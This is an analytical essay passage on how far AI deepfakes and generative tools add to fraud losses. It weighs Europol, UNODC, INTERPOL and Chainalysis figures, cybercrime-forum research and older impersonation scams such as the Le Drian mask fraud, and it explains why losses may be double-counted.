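For deepfakes of company executives, US$30 million is almost certainly too low. The three men charged in New York allegedly took US$129 million, more than four times as much, although their scheme ran for over a year and a half and many of the victims may never have filed a complaint with IC3. A company that reports this kind of fraud wants its money back, and the bank needs the account number and the time of the transfer to freeze the funds. The bank doesn't need to know whether the voice on the phone was synthetic, so the company may not mention it even if it suspects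 so.

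## Are these losses new, or old fraud with better tools?

Even a perfect count of AI-related fraud would not show how much of the money criminals would have stolen anyway. People who call these losses new may mean that criminals have a new method, that victims are losing money they would otherwise have kept, or that there is a new market where specialists sell AI tools to other criminals. Any of these could be true without the others. For example, criminals might switch to a new method that works no better than the old one, or specialists might sell many tools that hardly help the criminals who buy them.

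A hypothetical example shows why the second claim is the hardest to establish. Suppose a gang tries to defraud 100 firms and takes US$1 million from each one it deceives. Without cloned voices it would succeed at two firms, and with them it succeeds at three. All US$3 million is AI-enabled, but only US$1 million is additional. Now suppose that cloned voices don't raise the gang's success rate but save enough time for it to try 200 firms. It succeeds at four, so US$2 million is additional. In either case, the additional loss would be smaller if a rival gang would otherwise have robbed one of the extra firms a month later.

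Published totals do not include this subtraction. *The Hundred Million Dollar Heist and the Growing Problem of Deepfake Attacks* (Palmer, 2026) cites an analysis by the VPN company Surfshark that put losses to deepfake-enabled fraud at US$35 million in 2020 and more than US$1 billion in 2025. If those figures are right, criminals are using deepfakes far more than they did. But if the invented gang switched to cloned voices and still tried 100 firms, its AI-enabled takings would rise from zero to US$3 million, while its total takings would rise by only US$1 million.

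### Impersonation before deepfakes

In 2015 and 2016, a gang posed as Jean-Yves Le Drian, then the French defence minister, and asked wealthy and powerful people to pay for secret operations by the French state. On video calls, one of the gang wore a dark suit and a silicone mask of the minister and sat behind a fake official desk, according to Courthouse News. The set also included flags and a portrait of President François Hollande. The gang targeted more than 150 people and deceived three, according to the Monaco Tribune (2020). Those three lost about US$65 million.

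At most 2% of the attempts succeeded, but the average loss from those that did was more than US$20 million, not far below Arup's loss. Video calls were therefore already an unreliable check about eight years before the Arup fraud. The cover story of a secret state operation would also have suited the later gangs, since it discourages questions even better than a secret acquisition does.

Jonathan Ghertler used no mask. From May 2021 to February 2023, he posed as the founder of an investment firm and directed the chief executive of one of its portfolio companies to pay at least US$865,000 for a fictitious internal investigation. He obtained at least US$200,000 more in much the same way by posing as the general counsel of a private equity firm. Both investigations supposedly concerned links to Jeffrey Epstein, which presumably made the victims want to keep them secret. When FBI agents began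 asking about a payment, Ghertler posed as a partner at a global law firm and told them by phone that no crime had occurred because the money had been paid back.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Recidivist Defendant Sentenced To Six Years In Prison* does not mention AI. The defendant, Ghertler, also had federal convictions from 2001 and 2007 for posing as prominent lawyers and business leaders to get large transfers out of companies, long before voice cloning was useful to fraudsters. The scheme alleged in New York also relied mainly on a false executive, a false lawyer and a secret. The FBI has written that people have manipulated video and audio "similarly for decades".

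A silicone mask copies only one face, though, so the Le Drian gang would have needed a new mask for every new role. With the one they had, they could approach only people who might believe that the defence minister needed their money. The group charged in New York allegedly targeted thousands of companies, each with its own chief executive, and no one could have made a mask for each of them. The Arup employee also knew some of the faked colleagues personally, which made them harder to imitate convincingly than a minister whom most people know from television.

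Palmer calls deepfake CEO fraud "essentially an evolution" of business email compromise, which seems right. The deception is old, but criminals can now cheaply imitate almost anyone who appears in a few public videos.

### Cheaper attempts

Officials who think AI has changed fraud mostly point to speed and cost. Catherine De Bolle, writing as head of the EU police agency Europol, says in the foreword to *The evolving threat landscape. How encryption, proxies and AI are expanding cybercrime* (2026) that criminals use AI to increase their speed, efficiency and scope. Europol describes gangs outside the EU that use generative AI to tailor stories to people inside it. It also describes voice chatbots that screen victims "at industrial volume", so that human fraudsters spend time only on the promising ones.

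The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) made a similar argument in July 2026, writing that generative AI had "dramatically reduced the technical barriers and workforce requirements" for sophisticated fraud, according to Biometric Update's *Deepfakes become part of organized crime’s industrial technology stack*. UNODC added that criminals can use deepfaked video and voice during live calls and target victims in dozens of languages at once.

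The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* gives the clearest account of why this could matter. A romance or investment scam used to need a trained person who could keep up a conversation for weeks in the victim's language, so the number of staff limited the number of victims. AI removed that limit, but the con stayed the same. This change corresponds to the gang in the invented example suddenly being able to try 200 firms.

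The best figures come from Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments. According to Investment Executive, it compared known scammers who had bought AI tools with cryptocurrency to other scam operations. Those linked to AI vendors took in an average of US$3.2 million each, against US$719,000 for the others, figures that Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* also reports. The linked operations also generated 35.1 transfers a day, against 3.89 for the others.

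The gap of about US$2.5 million is not a reliable estimate of the loss AI adds per operation, because it contains errors in both directions and nobody has shown which is larger. Big, well-run gangs probably buy more of everything, including AI, and would have taken more than small ones without it, which would inflate the gap. The gap is also reduced because gangs that used a free AI tool, or paid for one by card, leave no trace on the blockchain and are counted in the comparison group.

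The Next Web interprets the figures as showing that AI-linked operations reach more people and persuade more of them. The figures support the first claim better than the second. AI-linked operations received nine times as many transfers but only four and a half times as much money, so if both kinds of operation last about equally long, their average transfer is about half the size. The figures don't include how many people each operation approached, so they can't show whether a given target became more likely to pay. Investment Executive also links AI to a rise in the average scam loss from US$782 in 2024 to US$2,764 in 2025, which is a little surprising if AI-linked operations take smaller payments.

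Losses in Asia have grown. UNODC (2024) estimated that scams cost victims in East and Southeast Asia between US$18 billion and US$37 billion in 2023. Its estimate for 2025 is US$88.3 billion to US$114.1 billion, according to OCCRP's *UN Report Details Southeast Asia’s Interconnected Criminal Economy*. But the later figure also covers Australia and New Zealand, and both include scams of every kind. Gangs in the region also cut staffing costs by luring people with false job offers and forcing them to run the scams, so forced labour may explain some of the growth that looks like the effect of cheap AI.

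Europol makes a better case that existing frauds have become faster and more personal than that AI has created new ones. The frauds that member states most often reported to it for the 2026 assessment are investment fraud, business email compromise, romance fraud, fake technical support and fraud against payment systems, all of which existed before generative AI. In March 2025, however, Europol said that voice cloning and live video deepfakes were "enabling new forms of fraud", according to Fortune (2025). It also predicts that AI agents, which can plan and carry out tasks on their own, will raise the threat to "unprecedented levels", but describes their criminal use as still developing.

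### What criminals tell each other

The most detailed evidence for the sceptical view comes from criminals' conversations. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) uses a Cambridge University archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels. The researchers selected 97,895 discussions related to AI that began between November 2022 and December 2025, used software to sort them by topic, and analysed about 3,200 closely. They then repeated the exercise on a smaller scale with data up to July 2026.

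Researchers found plenty of interest in deepfakes among forum members, but discussion of using them in commercial fraud was "largely speculative". Members who talked about voice cloning and faked video were mostly discussing news reports. The researchers conclude that AI has so far brought "an intensification and scaling" of the existing criminal economy "rather than a rupture".

AI was more useful to people running romance scams and similar schemes, who had relied on recycled photos, videos and scripts for years. In early 2025, one forum member claimed that he answered messages with a voice cloned in real time, which helped customers trust him, and that he had made live deepfake video calls in a few cases. Others were less impressed, and one predicted that if 5,000 forum members copied a scheme built around an AI-generated influencer, 4,995 would fail.

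Some of these fraudsters also complain that AI is hurting their business, because potential victims have grown warier of automated messages and lonely people now go straight to a chatbot. A few have returned to slower, more personal deception, and one advised a colleague who worked with a real woman to advertise that she was real and charge more. This is the best answer to the argument that cheaper attempts increase losses. They do so only while there are enough people left to deceive, and if every gang doubles its attempts, a smaller share may succeed.

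People who receive many AI-written romance messages may become suspicious of strangers online, but an accountant who gets one call a year from the chief executive hasn't had the same chance to learn to distrust such calls.

Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join, and acknowledge that deepfake fraud against companies may be confined to more professional groups. The men charged in New York, for example, had no obvious reason to discuss their work with beginners. The forums therefore provide little evidence about gangs like those that robbed Arup and Fideuram. They are more useful for testing the idea that AI has made such frauds possible for almost anyone, and they count against it, because beginners on open forums should have been among the first to benefit and to boast about it.

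Police records in Southeast Asia are just as sparse. INTERPOL's *Forged Realities* reports that Laos recorded no cases involving synthetic media in the past year and Cambodia recorded three. The Philippines recorded seven among 10,004 cybercrime cases, or 0.07%. INTERPOL considers the threat much larger, noting that police have no separate category for AI offences, victims may not recognise a fake, and officers often lack the training to register one. These are good reasons to distrust the counts, but they do not show how large the true number is.

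The two sides disagree less than their language suggests. Hughes and colleagues accept that criminals use AI to write approach e-mails and run large numbers of fake accounts, which is much of what Europol describes. But Europol expects the extra volume to produce more victims, whereas the forum members describe a crowded trade in which many of them struggle to make money.

### Who sells the tools, and who buys them

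Criminals can buy most of what a fraud requires. The Record reports that, according to UNODC, they no longer need to launder their own money or steal personal data because they can buy these components in underground markets, "often at very accessible prices". Some sellers also offer biometric data, such as images of faces, for use in deepfake scams. UNODC found strong evidence that data sellers were moving to the messaging service Telegram and seeking business from Southeast Asian gangs. Delphine Schantz, UNODC's regional representative, compares the gangs' business model to "corporate franchising", according to OCCRP.

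Much of this market has little to do with AI. Hughes and colleagues trace the shift from selling criminal tools to selling criminal services back to the 2000s. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) describes vendors who supplied infrastructure and laundering to criminals through Huione, a Cambodian group with a large online marketplace. In October 2025 police arrested seven Latvians who, according to Europol, rented out phone numbers. They ran 40,000 SIM cards in about 1,200 devices, and customers used the numbers to create more than 49 million online accounts. Europol's account does not mention AI.

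The evidence for a trade specifically in deepfakes is weaker. UNODC's most quoted figure, a rise of more than 600% in the first half of 2024, measures mentions of deepfake-related content aimed at criminal groups on the online platforms it monitored. The rise suggests that sellers were advertising the tools, or at least that people were discussing them, but it does not show that anyone bought them or that they worked. A large percentage rise can also start from a small base. Chainalysis has better evidence of buyers, since it traced payments from known scammers to AI vendors.

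Prices are harder to find. Hughes and colleagues reproduce a price list from 2023, but it is for harassment rather than fraud. The seller offered fake nude images of real women at US$1 each, or US$75 for 90. The researchers suggest tracking such prices over time as a rough test of AI companies' safeguards, because prices should rise when the safeguards make abuse harder. The same test would work for face-swaps and cloned voices. A steady fall in their prices would be good evidence that impersonation was becoming cheaper for criminals in practice.

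Forum members also discuss using faked images and video to get past identity checks when they set up false social media accounts. But the open forums show little sign of a thriving trade in AI tools built for crime. Hughes and colleagues describe waves of excitement about chatbots that sellers advertised as free of safety limits, but they found few reports of anyone using them successfully. People claiming to have developed one such product admitted that it was "nothing more than an unrestricted ChatGPT". The trade in resold accounts on mainstream chatbots is more active, and since January 2026 a growing number of the sellers have been swindling their customers.

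Europol still calls the dark web an important hub for malicious language models, but it also reports that fraud centres often rely on publicly available models whose safeguards they have bypassed. Hughes and colleagues found something similar. When forum members asked for bots that could browse websites like a person, others told them to use ordinary commercial products. A fraudster who can clone a voice with a mainstream product doesn't need a criminal supplier either. The weakness of the specialist market is therefore poor evidence that criminals are not using AI.

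Truță (2026), in *AI Is Turbocharging Scams Worldwide, INTERPOL Warns*, summarises INTERPOL's view that "fraud-as-a-service" platforms and cheap digital tools are making it easier to start committing fraud. That may well be true, but a beginner who rents phone numbers, a fake website and a launderer, and uses a chatbot for the messages, can start mainly because of the rented services, which are older than chatbots.

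### Counting the same money twice

False identity documents make losses harder to add up because, as FinCEN found, accounts opened with them often receive money that criminals have already stolen. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Transnational Email Fraud Scheme Nets Prison Terms for Four Defendants* describes such a case in Florida, with no mention of AI. A gang broke into victims' e-mail accounts, watched for genuine payments and then posed as business partners to redirect them, stealing more than US$38 million. Two of the four people sentenced, Leshea Moore and Justice Amoh, had opened bank accounts under fictitious identities, and the gang used such accounts to collect and launder the money.

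If Moore and Amoh had used AI-made driving licences and all the money had passed through their accounts, the victims would have reported US$38 million lost to business email compromise, and the banks might have reported the same US$38 million as suspicious activity involving deepfakes. Adding the two figures would give US$76 million, twice what the gang stole.

INTERPOL describes a case of this kind in Vietnam, where a ring used AI-generated identities to get past bank checks and laundered about US$39 million in seven months. Some or all of that money may have come from crimes that did not involve AI.

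Some losses involving faked documents should still count toward the total. If a criminal borrows from a bank under a false identity and disappears, the bank loses the money directly. If the criminal uses a fake document to open an account that only receives money stolen elsewhere, the fake may still have made the theft possible, because without the account the gang might have had to abandon the fraud. The loss would then be additional even though AI played no part in deceiving the victim. The victim's complaint is unlikely to reveal this, since victims usually know the account number but not how the criminals opened the account.
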